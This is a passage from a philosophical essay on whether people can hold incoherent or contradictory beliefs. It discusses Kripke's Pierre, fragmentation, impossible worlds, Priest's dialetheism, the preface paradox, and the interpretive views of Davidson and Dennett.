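Lewis then considers the objection that the imagined world cannot fit Pierre's beliefs, since Pierre believes that London is pretty. He responds by asking whether, when we give the content of a belief, we describe only the believer's inner state or also how that state is related to the outside world. If the relations count, there is no reason to expect a good logician to notice every contradiction among his beliefs, because the contradictions depend partly on facts outside his head. If only the inner state counts, Pierre's beliefs are consistent. Lewis does not claim to have solved the puzzle, but his question helps explain how Pierre's beliefs can be internally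 coherent and still contradict each other when an observer reports them in terms of the city they are about.

Worsnip's test supports the first verdict. Pierre can be fully aware of what he thinks about Londres and about London without feeling any pressure to give up either opinion. He would give one up at once if he learned that they were the same city, but that is a fact about the city rather than about his own mind.

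Seymour reaches a similar result by distinguishing material from intentional belief. A material report describes what a person in fact believes, whether or not she would recognise it. In the material sense, Oedipus wanted to marry his mother, because he wanted to marry Jocasta and Jocasta was his mother. An intentional report describes what a person takes herself to believe. On Seymour's analysis, Pierre intentionally believes that London is pretty if he materially believes it and also materially believes that he does.

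Seymour accepts that Pierre has contradictory beliefs in the material sense. A material report only has to preserve meaning, so we can translate a report of Pierre's English belief into French. An intentional report has to follow how Pierre himself would match the two languages, and he would not match "London" with "Londres". So Pierre never takes himself to believe that Londres is not pretty, and his intentional beliefs do not conflict.

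This describes Pierre well, but the material sense needs a limit. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if people materially believed every consequence of their material beliefs, Pierre would believe everything. In *Two Concepts of Belief*, Seymour avoids this kind of result by counting only the consequences that the reporter wants to assume. So what Pierre "in fact" believes depends partly on who is reporting it. Seymour also warns against equating his distinction with the one between content that depends only on the believer and content that depends on her surroundings. If Burge is right about his patient, for example, the community helps determine what the patient believes, yet he still knows that he believes he has arthritis in his thigh.

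### Coherent bets and false beliefs

Pierre's opinions fit together, and at least one of them is false. Some arithmetic shows how little the one has to do with the other. Suppose a woman will pay 0.70 for a bet that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, because she is 70 per cent confident of rain. She will also pay 0.50 for a bet that pays 1 if it does not rain. If she buys both, she spends 1.20, and exactly one of them pays:

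- If it rains, she ends up with 1 − 1.20 = −0.20.
- If it stays dry, she ends up with 1 − 1.20 = −0.20.

A bookmaker could sell her both bets and be certain of a profit without looking at a weather forecast. Her two degrees of confidence don't fit together, since they add up to 120 per cent. If she had valued the second bet at 0.30, she would not have faced a guaranteed loss.

A woman who is 99 per cent sure that Paris is in Spain, and 1 per cent sure that it isn't, will pay 0.99 for a bet that it is and 0.01 for a bet that it isn't. If she buys both, she breaks even, so her confidence is coherent. But if she buys only the first, she loses 0.99, almost five times as much as the woman who bet on the weather. Her belief also makes sense by outside standards, although it is false.

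Worsnip leaves it open whether the laws of probability are requirements of coherence in his sense. The first woman would probably change one of her prices as soon as she saw them side by side. But someone with opinions about a hundred connected events could know exactly how confident she was of each and not notice that the numbers broke the laws, because she hadn't done the sums. A bookmaker with a computer could still take her money. She would be coherent as far as she could tell, but he would be applying a standard she hadn't managed to apply.

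### Beliefs that float

A set of beliefs can also be consistent and closely connected without having much to do with the world. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality, imagines an English professor who teaches that the novelist Wulky Wilkinsen is a "retropositional author", as shown by the "alienated resublimation" in his books. The professor can explain each term only by referring to the other. A student who remembers this will pass the quiz but won't know what to expect when she reads the books. Yudkowsky calls such beliefs "floating" because they connect only to each other and not to any experience the believer anticipates.

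The student has one advantage over the pupil with "Blahbedy red", since she can infer one claim about Wilkinsen from the other. Her one expectation is that the professor will give her a mark for the right answer, but it comes from a belief about which words he wants, like the ploughman's belief about the mathematician. Yudkowsky hesitates over whether she has a belief about Wilkinsen at all.

Yudkowsky's test allows beliefs that are not themselves expectations about experience. His example is atoms, which exist though nobody sees them. A belief may also need other beliefs before it predicts anything. Suppose you drop a bowling ball from a roof. You believe that the building is about 120 metres high and that gravity accelerates things at 9.8 metres per second per second. Neither belief is about what you will hear, but from the two together you can predict a crash about five seconds later.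 He suggests asking what a belief rules out, since a belief compatible with anything that might happen is floating.

The obvious objection is that many good beliefs predict very little. A man may remember that his grandmother hummed while she cooked on a particular evening forty years ago. Nobody recorded it, everyone else who was there has died, and nothing he will experience depends on it. Yet the belief is clear and may well be true. It is linked to what he heard that evening. A test based only on what a person expects to experience next will miss that link. Beliefs about pure mathematics and about right and wrong are harder for Yudkowsky to account for, because it is unclear whether they need any link to sensory experience, past or future. Someone who believes there are infinitely many prime numbers can prove it and use it in other proofs, whereas the student can only reason in a circle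 about "retropositional".

Yudkowsky is also giving advice about which beliefs to keep, whereas Carnap offers a theory of meaning. Yudkowsky's example of phlogiston, the substance that was supposed to explain fire, shows why the two should be kept separate. He says that belief in phlogiston made no advance predictions, but chemists argued about it partly by weighing metals, which gained weight when heated in air although they were supposed to be losing phlogiston. Even if its defenders later explained away every such result, people had understood the belief well enough to see what might count against it.

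### What each theory of belief requires

Representationalists require a belief to cohere only with closely related beliefs, so it can still be a belief despite a contradiction elsewhere in the believer's mind. Pierre can have one representation of the city he read about and another of the city he lives in, and both can function normally. Those who think that a representation's content depends on links to the world or to other speakers also require some external coherence. They may doubt that the student has any belief about Wilkinsen's retropositionality, however carefully she has stored the words.

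Dispositionalists require only rough coherence among a person's dispositions. The student who recites the formula about force has one of the right dispositions but few of the others. When the conversation is in French, Pierre has many of the dispositions of someone who thinks London is pretty, but when he looks out of his window he has many of the opposite ones. A dispositionalist can decline to say what Pierre really believes, as with Tom, who says he has milk but keeps buying more.

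Interpretationists rely the most on coherence, because they use it to work out what someone believes. In Worsnip's example, Tim wants a beer and heads for the fridge. Unless an observer assumes that his beliefs and intentions fit together, she could just as well conclude that he thinks the only beer is in the garage. She need not assume that he is right about where the beer is, or even that he has good evidence, since he may have drunk the last one the night before and forgotten. Worsnip thinks an interpreter has to assume only that people are disposed to be coherent when their own states of mind are clear to them.

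The coherence that matters here is Tim's own, but an observer judges it and reports it in her own words. For example, an observer who records only that Pierre believes London is pretty and believes London is not pretty cannot tell whether he would accept a free weekend in "Londres". If she adds that he thinks Londres and London are different cities, she can predict that he would be delighted by the offer, at least until he saw that the ticket was for London.

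## Can anyone believe a contradiction?

Pierre would never accept the sentence "London is pretty and London is not pretty". At most he has two beliefs that contradict each other, which is different from having one belief whose content is a contradiction. Three kinds of report are easy to confuse here:

- S believes that p, and S believes that not-p.
- S believes that p and not-p.
- S believes that p, and S does not believe that p.

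Anyone who makes the last report contradicts herself, whatever S is like. Someone who makes either of the other two only says something odd about S. In *Being of Two Minds*, Salmon (1995) notes that logic alone does not rule out the first report. If disbelieving something means believing its denial, a person could believe and disbelieve the same thing, and a logician who wants to exclude this must add a postulate that nobody does both. Salmon thinks people like Pierre show that this postulate is false.

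To get from the first report to the second, we need the principle that anyone who believes p and believes q also believes "p and q". Much of what follows depends on whether that principle is true.

### Four worlds and an empty set

The principle follows if contents are sets of possible worlds. Suppose worlds can differ only in whether there is milk in Tom's fridge and whether his door is locked. Then there are four possible worlds.

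| World | Milk in the fridge | Door locked |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no |
| w3 | no | yes |
| w4 | no | no |

The content of "There is milk in the fridge" is the set of worlds where it is true, {w1, w2}. The content of "The door is locked" is {w1, w3}. Joining the two sentences with "and" leaves only the world in both sets, {w1}.

We can describe everything Tom believes with one more set, which contains every world consistent with his beliefs. He believes a proposition if it is true in every world in this set. If his only belief is that there is milk, his set is {w1, w2}. He has no belief about whether the door is locked, because it is locked in one of these worlds and unlocked in the other. When he finds out that it is locked, he drops w2 from the set.

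"There is milk in the fridge" and "There is no milk in the fridge" have the contents {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}, which share no world, so the content of their conjunction is the empty set. "The door is locked and the door is not locked" also has the empty set as its content, and so does any false statement of arithmetic. A pupil who thinks that 9139 is prime would therefore have the same belief as someone who thinks that Tom's fridge both does and doesn't contain milk.

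Suppose Tom believes the contradiction about milk. His set can contain only worlds where the contradiction is true, and there are none, so the set is empty. Every proposition is then trivially true in all the worlds in his set, because the set contains no world where it is false. So he believes that the door is locked, that it is unlocked and that Paris is in Spain. The same happens if he believes separately that there is milk and that there is none, because his set would have to lie inside both {w1, w2} and {w3, w4}, which have no worlds in common.

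Classical logic has a similar result, known as explosion:

1. There is milk in the fridge, and there is no milk in the fridge.
2. So there is milk in the fridge.
3. So there is milk in the fridge or Paris is in Spain.
4. But there is no milk in the fridge.
5. So Paris is in Spain.

In classical logic, a contradiction entails every claim. But people with contradictory beliefs about milk don't go on to believe that Paris is in Spain, so a theory of belief has to block that inference at some point.

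### Lewis in Princeton

Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis kept the possible worlds but gave up the assumption that each person has only one set of them. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis used one of his own mistakes as an example. He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. His first two beliefs therefore imply that the street and the railway are at least 50 degrees apart, while the third implies that they are at most 20 degrees apart.

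Lewis did not think he had believed all three claims together. His beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments that were active in different situations. In one fragment, the street ran east-west and the railway ran parallel to it, while in the other, the railway ran north-south and the street ran parallel to it. Each fragment was consistent, and Lewis believed whatever was true according to at least one of them. The conjunction of the three claims was true according to neither, so he did not believe it. Once he put the fragments together, he changed his mind and decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

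The same treatment works for Tom, who says there is milk in the fridge and then drives out to buy more. He has one set, {w1, w2}, for answering questions and another, {w3, w4}, for shopping, and neither is empty. On this account, a person can safely draw a conclusion from any single belief, but two premises may come from different fragments, so even the step from "p" and "q" to "p and q" can lead to something the person doesn't believe.

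Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, objects that in the cases where philosophers usually talk of fragments, the word does not refer to anything psychological. If so, to say that Tom has two fragments may only repeat that he uses a piece of information for some purposes and not for others. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, make the idea more precise by tying each fragment to a particular condition of choice. They represent a fragment by degrees of confidence, and as a person's attention shifts, new batches of obvious logical information become available to her. This specifies when a fragment should be active. But a theorist who can add a fragment for each choice that is hard to explain can fit almost any behaviour, so Norby's worry remains until there is independent evidence of where the divisions lie.

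Dividing a mind into fragments also doesn't explain how someone can hold a single belief that could not be true. The pupil who thinks that 9139 is prime may have no conflicting belief to assign to another fragment, and her belief is true in no possible world. Stalnaker would have to treat it as a belief about the sentence "9139 is prime".

### Adding impossible worlds

Jaakko Hintikka suggested in the 1970s adding impossible worlds to the possible ones, and Francesco Berto and Mark Jago develop the idea in *Impossible Worlds* (2019). An impossible world is a way things could not have been, and a set of sentences describing such a situation can serve as one. Suppose that in world w5 the fridge both does and doesn't contain milk, and the door is simply locked. In w6 the fridge simply contains milk, and the door is both locked and not locked. The two contradictions now have different contents,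 {w5} and {w6}. If Tom's set is {w5}, he believes the contradiction about milk but does not believe that the door is unlocked.

It is hard to say which impossible worlds to allow. If any set of sentences counts as a world, some world will include "There is milk in the fridge and the door is locked" but not "There is milk in the fridge". Someone could then believe the conjunction without believing its first half, and the theory would not explain why people hardly ever do.

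Hintikka therefore allowed only worlds whose contradictions are well hidden. But a long proof consists of short, obvious steps. A world where the premises are true and the conclusion is not must break an obvious rule at one of these steps, so its fault is never very deeply hidden. Jago answers that a rational person's beliefs do fail at some obvious step, but it is always indeterminate which one, much as it is indeterminate which lost hair makes a man bald. That is plausible for long proofs, but it doesn't help with the contradiction about milk. Hintikka's restriction excludes w5, which a theorist needs in order to describe somebody who believes that contradiction.

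### Propositions with parts

If contents have parts, we can distinguish impossible beliefs by what they are about. In *Illogical Belief*, Salmon holds that a proposition expressed with a proper name contains the thing named. On this kind of view, one of the contradictions about Tom's house contains the fridge and the other contains the door. A person who believes one need not believe the other, or believe that Paris is in Spain.

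Richard (2013), in *Marcus on Belief and Belief in the Impossible*, argues that dispositionalists should also prefer contents with parts. "Richard threw the ball" and "Richard threw the ball if and only if 17 × 3 = 51" are true in the same possible worlds. But someone can be disposed to act on the first, for instance by trying to catch the ball, without any disposition that concerns the number 51.

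However, the theory no longer explains the connections between beliefs that the possible-worlds account explained automatically. "There is milk and the door is locked" and "The door is locked and there is milk" have their parts in a different order, so they may count as different propositions. We then need a separate account of reasoning to explain why everyone who believes one believes the other.

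A proposition's parts alone also fail to distinguish some beliefs that we would like to keep apart. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus. If the proposition contains the planet itself, an astronomer who denied that Hesperus was Phosphorus believed that Venus was not Venus. Salmon accepts results like this and adds that people can take one proposition in different ways, mistaking it for two. In Salmon's extension of Kripke's story, Pierre also learns Italian and supposes that "Londra" names yet another city, about which he has no opinion. He then believes the single proposition that London is pretty, disbelieves it and suspends judgement on it. Pierre is reasonable because of how he takes the proposition, so we can no longer tell what to expect of him from the proposition alone.

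### Marcus: withdrawing the report

The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus held that if someone believes that p, then it is possible that p. Richard explains that she accepted that a person could believe that London is pretty and also believe that London is not pretty, but did not think that anyone could believe the conjunction of the two.

Marcus compared belief with knowledge. If Tom says he knows there is milk and the fridge turns out to be empty, he has to admit that he never knew it. Similarly, she thought, someone who learns that what they claimed to believe is impossible should withdraw the claim to have believed it. *Barcan Marcus on Belief and Rationality* (Olsson, 2015) quotes a passage in which Marcus reports her own intuition that she would say she had been mistaken in claiming to have the belief, rather than that she had changed it.

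Olsson finds it more natural to say that we once held a false belief and have now corrected it. He also thinks the comparison with knowledge is elegant but gives little reason to think the claim is true. Richard objects that someone who wrongly claimed to believe p presumably thought that she believed it. But if nobody can believe p, her believing it is impossible, so by Marcus's own principle she could not have thought that she did.

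Mathematical cases make the principle look less plausible. *How to Believe the Impossible* (1990) mentions mathematicians who have "proven" theorems that turned out to be false. Suppose that two mathematicians disagree about an unsettled conjecture in arithmetic. If arithmetic could not have been otherwise, one of them is defending something impossible. Marcus would have to say that only one of them has a belief about the conjecture and that nobody can yet tell which. But both seem to have beliefs, just as Williamson's Mary and John did about life on other planets. Brown (1991), in *Believing the impossible*, argues that if Marcus's defence of her view succeeded, it would justify rejecting many of our ordinary belief reports. He still finds something correct and important in her argument.

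Her best argument concerns action. Beliefs are supposed to guide us towards our ends, and she asked what it would be to act as if something impossible were true. Richard replies with a variation on Aesop's fable. A dog crossing a stream on a plank, with meat in its mouth, sees its reflection and mistakes the reflected meat for a second piece. It plans to put its own piece down, fetch the other, lay it on top of the first and carry off both. Since there is only one piece, the dog plans to put that piece on top of that same piece, and believes that it will, yet we can understand why it lets go of the meat.

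This shows that behaviour based on an impossible belief can make sense, but only because the dog perceives the meat in two ways, by sight and by taste, and does not connect them. Someone who believed that a door was both locked and not locked, and was not confused about which door it was, would still have no way to act on that belief. In her last paper on the subject, Marcus presented her claim as a proposal to revise the concept of belief. Examples cannot refute such a proposal, but she then needs to show what we would gain from it. Olsson doubts that it solves even the puzzle about Pierre, who would still be a rational man with two beliefs that cannot both be true.

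### Priest and the liar

Graham Priest says that he believes some contradictions and knows they are contradictions. His standard case is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". If it is true, then it is false, as it says. If it is false, then what it says is so, and it is true. Most logicians look for a mistake in this reasoning, but Priest accepts the conclusion that the sentence is both true and false. In *What Is So Bad About Contradictions?* (1998), his answer is "maybe nothing much", but only for some contradictions. He thinks it would be irrational to believe that he is a fried egg, and so irrational to believe that he both is and is not one.

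Priest can believe some contradictions without being committed to all of them because he rejects explosion. In his logic, a sentence may be true only, false only, or both. An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true whenever all its premises are. Let A be both true and false, and let B be false only. "A or B" is true, because A is true. "Not A" is also true, because A is false. But B is not true, so we cannot infer it from the other two. In the argument about milk and Paris, Priest would reject the last step.

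Lewis refused to take seriously the idea that a contradiction could be true. "No truth does have, and no truth could have, a true negation," he wrote, and he admitted that this was dogmatic. He said that Priest and his ally Richard Routley had questioned so much that they left him no undisputed ground to argue from.

Lewis objects that Priest is wrong about the liar, not that Priest fails to believe what he says. If contradictions are impossible, Marcus has to claim that Priest doesn't believe what he says, which is much harder to defend. Priest draws conclusions from his view, rejects rules of inference because of it and answers objections to it. If he were mistaken about believing it, we would expect some sign of that in what he does. The demand that belief guide action is also easier to meet here than in the door example, since there is little anyone could do about the liar sentence except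 reason and argue.

### Hidden and obvious contradictions

*Thinking Impossible Things* describes an argument that no rational person can believe anything impossible. According to the argument, anyone who directly grasps an impossible proposition must know that it is impossible, and no rational person accepts what she knows to be impossible. The first premise is doubtful, because a pupil can understand "9139 is prime" as well as her teacher does and still have to do some division to find out that it could not be true.

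People often accept something and later discover that it contains a contradiction, but Oza (2020), in *Logical Form and the Limits of Thought*, doesn't think they can accept a contradiction that is obvious to them. He imagines Inspector Morse investigating a murder. Witnesses saw the suspect, K, walking away from the scene that night, but a train ticket shows that K had left shortly before. With evidence on both sides, Morse may draw various conclusions, but he cannot conclude that K did and did not commit the murder. According to Oza, someone who tries to judge an obvious contradiction like this is not thinking at all while he tries.

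How obvious a contradiction is varies from person to person and with the time of day. A tired or distracted juror might assent to a long statement in which a lawyer would notice a contradiction at once. So an observer cannot tell from the words alone whether someone who assents has accepted a hidden contradiction or failed to think.

Priest is neither tired nor distracted. Oza says we cannot judge a contradiction if we are aware that it is one, which seems to rule out Priest's belief. But Oza also says that logical compulsions can give way to other reasons, and he counts a person as thinking if she finds a contradiction unacceptable but decides "upon theoretical reflection" that it has to be true. That describes Priest rather well. The exception seems right, but it weakens the rule. Oza can still say that nobody believes an obvious contradiction for no reason, which is true of Morse and allows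 for Priest's belief.

### The preface paradox

Every case so far has involved an unusual theory, a confusion or a lapse of attention, but in 1965 the logician David Makinson described one that involves none of these. A careful author has checked and believes each claim in her book. She also knows that long books nearly always contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers surely contains at least one.

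Suppose that the book makes 100 claims, that each is 99 per cent likely to be true, and that they are independent of one another. The probability that they are all true is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37.

So she should be 99 per cent confident of each claim and 63 per cent confident that at least one is false. That 63 per cent may be too low for belief, but with 500 claims she should be over 99 per cent confident that at least one is false, which is higher than her confidence in any single claim.

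Her beliefs cannot all be true, and she knows it. But she does not believe a contradiction, because she denies the conjunction of her claims. Her mind need not be divided either, since she could read the whole book with the preface open beside her and still have no reason to change anything. So the principle that people believe the conjunction of everything they believe fails even for someone who is thinking clearly.

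*Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991) argues that a person can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements, but not if she knows it is inconsistent. It considers an apparent counterexample to the second claim, the preface paradox, in which an author believes every statement in her book but also believes that at least one of them is false. One reply is that the author doesn't believe her statements and only thinks each of them very likely. But if a 1 per cent chance of error rules out belief, people believe much less than we suppose.

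The preface does not show that she could reasonably believe both p and not-p. If she is 99 per cent confident of a claim, she should be only 1 per cent confident of its denial. Small doubts about hundreds of claims can add up to a large doubt that all of them are true, but a claim and its denial can never both be more likely than not.

### Why a contradiction is not nonsense

Toland held that contradictions are meaningless, and Berkeley seems to have agreed. In a passage from his *Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710) that Olsson discusses, Berkeley wrote that people only imagine they believe such propositions, which "have no meaning in them". Marcus objected to reports of belief in the impossible, but she did not call the impossible meaningless.

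She was right not to follow Berkeley. We can tell that "The door is locked and the door is not locked" is false just by understanding it, without looking at the door. Its negation is true, whereas negating "Blahbedy red" produces only more nonsense. Contradictions are also useful in proofs. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician supposes that there is one, derives a contradiction and rejects the supposition. As Oza notes, she doesn't have to believe the contradiction to do this. But she does have to understand it to know that something has gone wrong. Even on the possible-worlds account, a contradiction has a content, the empty set, while "Blahbedy red" is not assigned any set. Wittgenstein made a similar distinction in the *Tractatus*, where he compared the place of contradictions in our symbolism to that of zero in arithmetic.

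Contradictions are a weaker test than nonsense of whether people can believe what makes no sense. The four-step argument does not apply to contradictions, because "p and not-p" expresses a proposition. So Priest is not a counterexample to it, even if he believes that the liar sentence is both true and false. If Morse cannot believe that K is both guilty and innocent, it is because his understanding of the claim prevents him from accepting it. The pupil who reveres "Blahbedy red" has no claim to accept or reject.

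## How irrational can a believer be?

Priest draws conclusions from his view of the liar sentence and answers objections to it, so it is hard to deny that he believes it. If he did neither, and was just as hard to follow on everyday subjects such as trains and doors, an observer would have little reason to credit him with that belief or any other. Many philosophers conclude that a mind must meet some minimal standard of rationality to have beliefs. Smithies, Lennon and Samuels, in *Delusions and Madmen*, call this the rationality constraint and list Davidson, Dennett and Lewis among its defenders. This claim is stronger than the claim that people ought to be rational. A person who breaks all her promises has still made them, but on this view a person who broke every rule of reasoning would have no beliefs.

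### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson asked how an interpreter with no dictionary and no knowledge of a speaker's beliefs could come to understand him. He called this radical interpretation. He allowed the interpreter to know which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. She can learn little from this alone, because whether he holds a sentence true depends on both what it means and what he believes. If she knew either, she could work out the other, but at the start she knows neither.

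The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains the procedure with an example from Quine, in which a stranger says "Gavagai!" as a rabbit runs past. In outline, the interpreter might proceed like this:

1. She notes that the stranger holds "Gavagai" true at noon on Saturday, when he can see a rabbit.
2. After observing him and his neighbours many more times, she concludes that they hold it true when, and only when, they can see a rabbit.
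3. She assumes that they are right about such things. She infers that "Gavagai" is true, when one of them says it, if and only if the speaker can see a rabbit.
4. She looks for logical patterns. If they hold a long sentence true only when they hold both halves true, the word between the halves may mean "and".
5. She divides the sentences into words and uses these to interpret sentences about things nobody can see. If the results make the speakers look foolish, she goes back and changes an earlier step.

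Her observations fit equally well with the theory that "Gavagai" means that there is a fox, and that these people mistake every rabbit for a fox. She can reject this theory only by assuming that they usually see what is in front of them. To find logical patterns, she also has to assume that they reason more or less logically. Philosophers call this pair of assumptions the principle of charity. "Charity is forced on us," Davidson (1974) wrote in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, because an interpreter cannot begin without counting people right in most matters.

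People also interpret their friends in this way. Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each. Suppose a ketch sails by and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, Davidson thought it more plausible that he uses "yawl" in his own way than that he is wrong about the boat. Burge might well have disagreed, since he held his patient to the common meaning of "arthritis" and so credited him with a false belief. Your friend's response to correction would help you decide between these interpretations. If he accepts a sailor's correction, as the patient accepted his doctor's, he probably had a false belief, but if he says that this is just what he calls such boats, Davidson's interpretation is better.

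### What charity rules out

Your friend can have a false belief about yawls only if he has many true ones, such as that a yawl is a boat and that it floats. If he also said that yawls grow on trees and taste of lemon, we would conclude that he was talking about a fruit. Each further mistake makes it less clear what he is mistaken about. Davidson concluded that we could never be in a position to judge that other people's beliefs were radically different from our own.

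This argument does not rule out an isolated incoherent belief. Davidson wrote that his method could not eliminate disagreement and was not meant to, and he left room for errors that the interpreter can explain. Cosmas, for example, cited Scripture to defend a flat Earth. An interpreter makes better sense of him by attributing this false belief to him than by supposing that his word for "flat" meant "round". Similarly, an interpreter who has followed Priest's reasoning about the liar sentence can credit him with believing a contradiction.

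The principle of charity gives an interpreter a reason to look for other explanations before she attributes a contradictory belief. Suppose she translates a stranger's sentence as "The door is locked and the door is not locked." She may have mistranslated "and", or he may be talking about two doors. She should attribute the contradictory belief only if such explanations fail and she can see why he might have accepted it.

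Wholesale incoherence, by contrast, would stop the interpreter at the second step. If the stranger accepted "Gavagai" and its denial equally often, whatever he could see, no meaning would fit his words better than any other, so she could not even say what he was wrong about.

Most people fall between these extremes. *The Normative Character of Interpretation and Mental Explanation* (Thorn, 1998) considers formal measures of coherence that could guide an interpreter. One of them, the level of incoherence, is usually defined as the smallest number of consistent groups that a set of beliefs can be sorted into. A consistent set has level 1. Lewis's three beliefs about Nassau Street and the railway have level 2, because any two are consistent but all three together are not. A set that includes the belief that a door is locked and not locked has no level, because no consistent group can contain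 that belief. The measure therefore treats one self-contradictory belief as worse than any number of conflicts between beliefs, which seems wrong for Priest, whose other beliefs fit together quite well.

The pupil who reveres "Blahbedy red" always holds it true, so an interpreter cannot learn what would make it true by watching when the pupil accepts it. People also always hold "Two and two make four" true, but they use it when they count sheep or share bread, so the interpreter can connect it with sentences she already understands. The interpreter can find no such connections for "Blahbedy red".

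According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson infers the norms of coherence that govern belief from the constraints on a successful interpreter. This inference is open to doubt, because an assumption we need for an inquiry can still be false. A doctor may have to assume that a patient's heart is on the left to examine him, but a few people have their hearts on the right. Davidson can answer that meaning, unlike the position of a heart, is essentially something that other people could discover. If nobody could interpret a speaker even in principle, he would mean nothing. Representationalists need not accept this about belief, because they think a person's beliefs depend on his representations, whether or not anyone can work these out from his behaviour.

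### The chess computer and the thermostat

Dennett's argument for the rationality constraint does not depend on speech, so it also covers animals and machines. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways of predicting a chess computer's next move. An observer can take the physical stance and work from the state of the circuits and the laws of nature, or take the design stance and work from the program, assuming that every part does its job. An observer who takes the intentional stance ignores the circuits and the program and works out the most rational move, given the computer's goals, the rules and its information about the board.

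Predicting a chess computer's moves from the physical stance would take far more calculation than anyone could manage, and Dennett thought the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the program. But an opponent who sees that the computer can checkmate him with its queen can predict that it will, even if he knows nothing about programming. He might say that the computer wants to win and believes his king is exposed. In 1971 Dennett claimed only that the opponent would make the same prediction whatever he called the computer's states, not that the computer really has this belief.

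The opponent has to assume rationality because we cannot predict behavior from beliefs and desires alone. In another of Dennett's examples, a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We expect it to go for the cheese because we assume it will do what makes sense given what it believes and wants. Without that assumption, we could not rule out that it would run to the cat. When we wrongly predict what a person will do, we first suppose she did not know something or wanted something else, and only later question her rationality.

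Dennett required a believer to do more than store information. A sheikh who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English has its information only in a weak sense, because he cannot use it to decide what to do. Someone who has memorised a Latin creed without understanding it is in much the same position.

In "True Believers" (1981), Dennett considered simpler objects, such as a lectern. We could say that it believes it is already in the best place and wants to stay there, but this tells us only that it will not move, which we already knew. A thermostat is a harder case. We can say that it believes the room is too cold and turns on the boiler because it wants the room to be warmer. Dennett was willing to call this a very simple belief, but he saw little reason to say that it is about a room in particular, since the same device could control something other than a room's temperature.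 If engineers gave it more ways to sense its surroundings and act on them, we could say more precisely what its states were about. Dennett did not think real belief would begin at any particular point in this process.

Jonathan Bennett, who broadly sympathised with Dennett, thought this went too far. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, he proposed a "unity condition", which allows us to speak of thoughts and wants only when doing so unites episodes that would otherwise seem unrelated. A simple thermostat turns on the boiler in the same way every time, when a metal strip bends in the cold and closes a switch. Sydney might get her beer by opening the fridge, going to a shop or ringing a neighbour. These actions have little in common except that each is a sensible way to get a beer, given what she believes. Bennett's condition explains why it seems wrong to credit thermostats with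 beliefs, but it does not set a sharp boundary, because the behaviour that a description unites can be more or less varied.

### Real patterns

An obvious objection is that the stance makes belief a matter of convenience. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a critique first published in 1981, Stich (2011) recounts that in 1971 Dennett called the decision to adopt the stance pragmatic, and that he later called beliefs and desires "idealized fictions". A being that could calculate the path of every particle would never need to attribute beliefs to anyone, but it would be odd if people lost their beliefs whenever it was watching.

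Dennett replied in "True Believers" that this being would still miss something. Suppose a woman answers the phone, hears that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner and asks him to pick up some wine. Anyone who overhears her can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The being could predict this too, but only by an enormous calculation, and it would have no idea how the eavesdropper had done it so easily.

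In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett explained more exactly what it would miss. He described a frame of ten rows, each with ninety dots. Every row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the frame shows five black blocks separated by white gaps. Describing the frame dot by dot takes 900 bits, or yes-or-no answers. "Blocks of ten, starting with black" is a much shorter description. If the printer randomly gets some dots wrong, we also have to say which ones, and information theory gives the average number of bits this takes.

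| Dots printed wrongly | Bits needed to say which |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 73 |
| 10 per cent | 422 |
| 25 per cent | 730 |
| 50 per cent | 900 |

Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. By this test, the blocks are still a real pattern when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but not when half are, because mentioning the blocks then doesn't shorten the description.

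He thought of beliefs as patterns of this kind in what people do. If Tom believes there is milk in the fridge, we can predict a good deal of what he will do and say. The predictions sometimes fail because he is tired or the phone rings, but he has the belief as long as they do much better than guesswork. This answers the objection about convenience, because the pattern exists whether or not observers choose to use it.

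A real pattern in someone's behaviour may still leave it unclear what they believe. If Bob believes that the Father, the Son and the Holy Ghost are one, we can predict that he will say so and object when others deny it. But we would predict the same if he believed only that the sentence stating this doctrine was true. To tell these beliefs apart, we would need to know what else he infers from the doctrine and what else he does because of it, and he may infer and do very little.

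Dennett and Davidson agreed that incompatible interpretations may fit a person equally well, but Dennett thought they could differ more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares rival interpretations, as Davidson saw them, to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales that describe the same temperatures. Dennett thought that rival interpretations could even lead to conflicting predictions about what a person will do on some occasions.

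### Eleven cents change

Stich's critique includes an example that Dennett took up in "Making Sense of Ourselves" (1981). A boy is selling lemonade for 12 cents a glass. A customer pays with a quarter (25 cents), and after a moment's thought the boy gives him 11 cents change instead of 13. Several beliefs would make this a reasonable thing to do:

- The boy believes that a quarter is worth 23 cents.
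- He believes that the lemonade costs 14 cents.
- He believes that 25 minus 12 is 11.
- He believes that the coins he is handing over add up to 13 cents.

Further questions might settle the matter. If he says that 25 minus 12 is 11 whenever anyone asks, he has a false belief about arithmetic. But he might know the price and the value of a quarter, subtract correctly when asked, and give the next customer the correct 13 cents. None of the beliefs about money or arithmetic would then fit the rest of what he says and does.

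Stich thought this was a problem for Dennett, because ordinary people can easily say that the boy miscalculated the change, whereas someone taking the intentional stance has to assume that he is rational. Dennett replied that when someone makes a slip, there may be no answer to the question of exactly what he believed. To explain the slip, we have to switch to the design stance and ask how the boy does sums and where the process went wrong. In a review of one of Dennett's books, Stich reports Dennett's general view that it is a philosopher's myth that each belief has a single, precise content.

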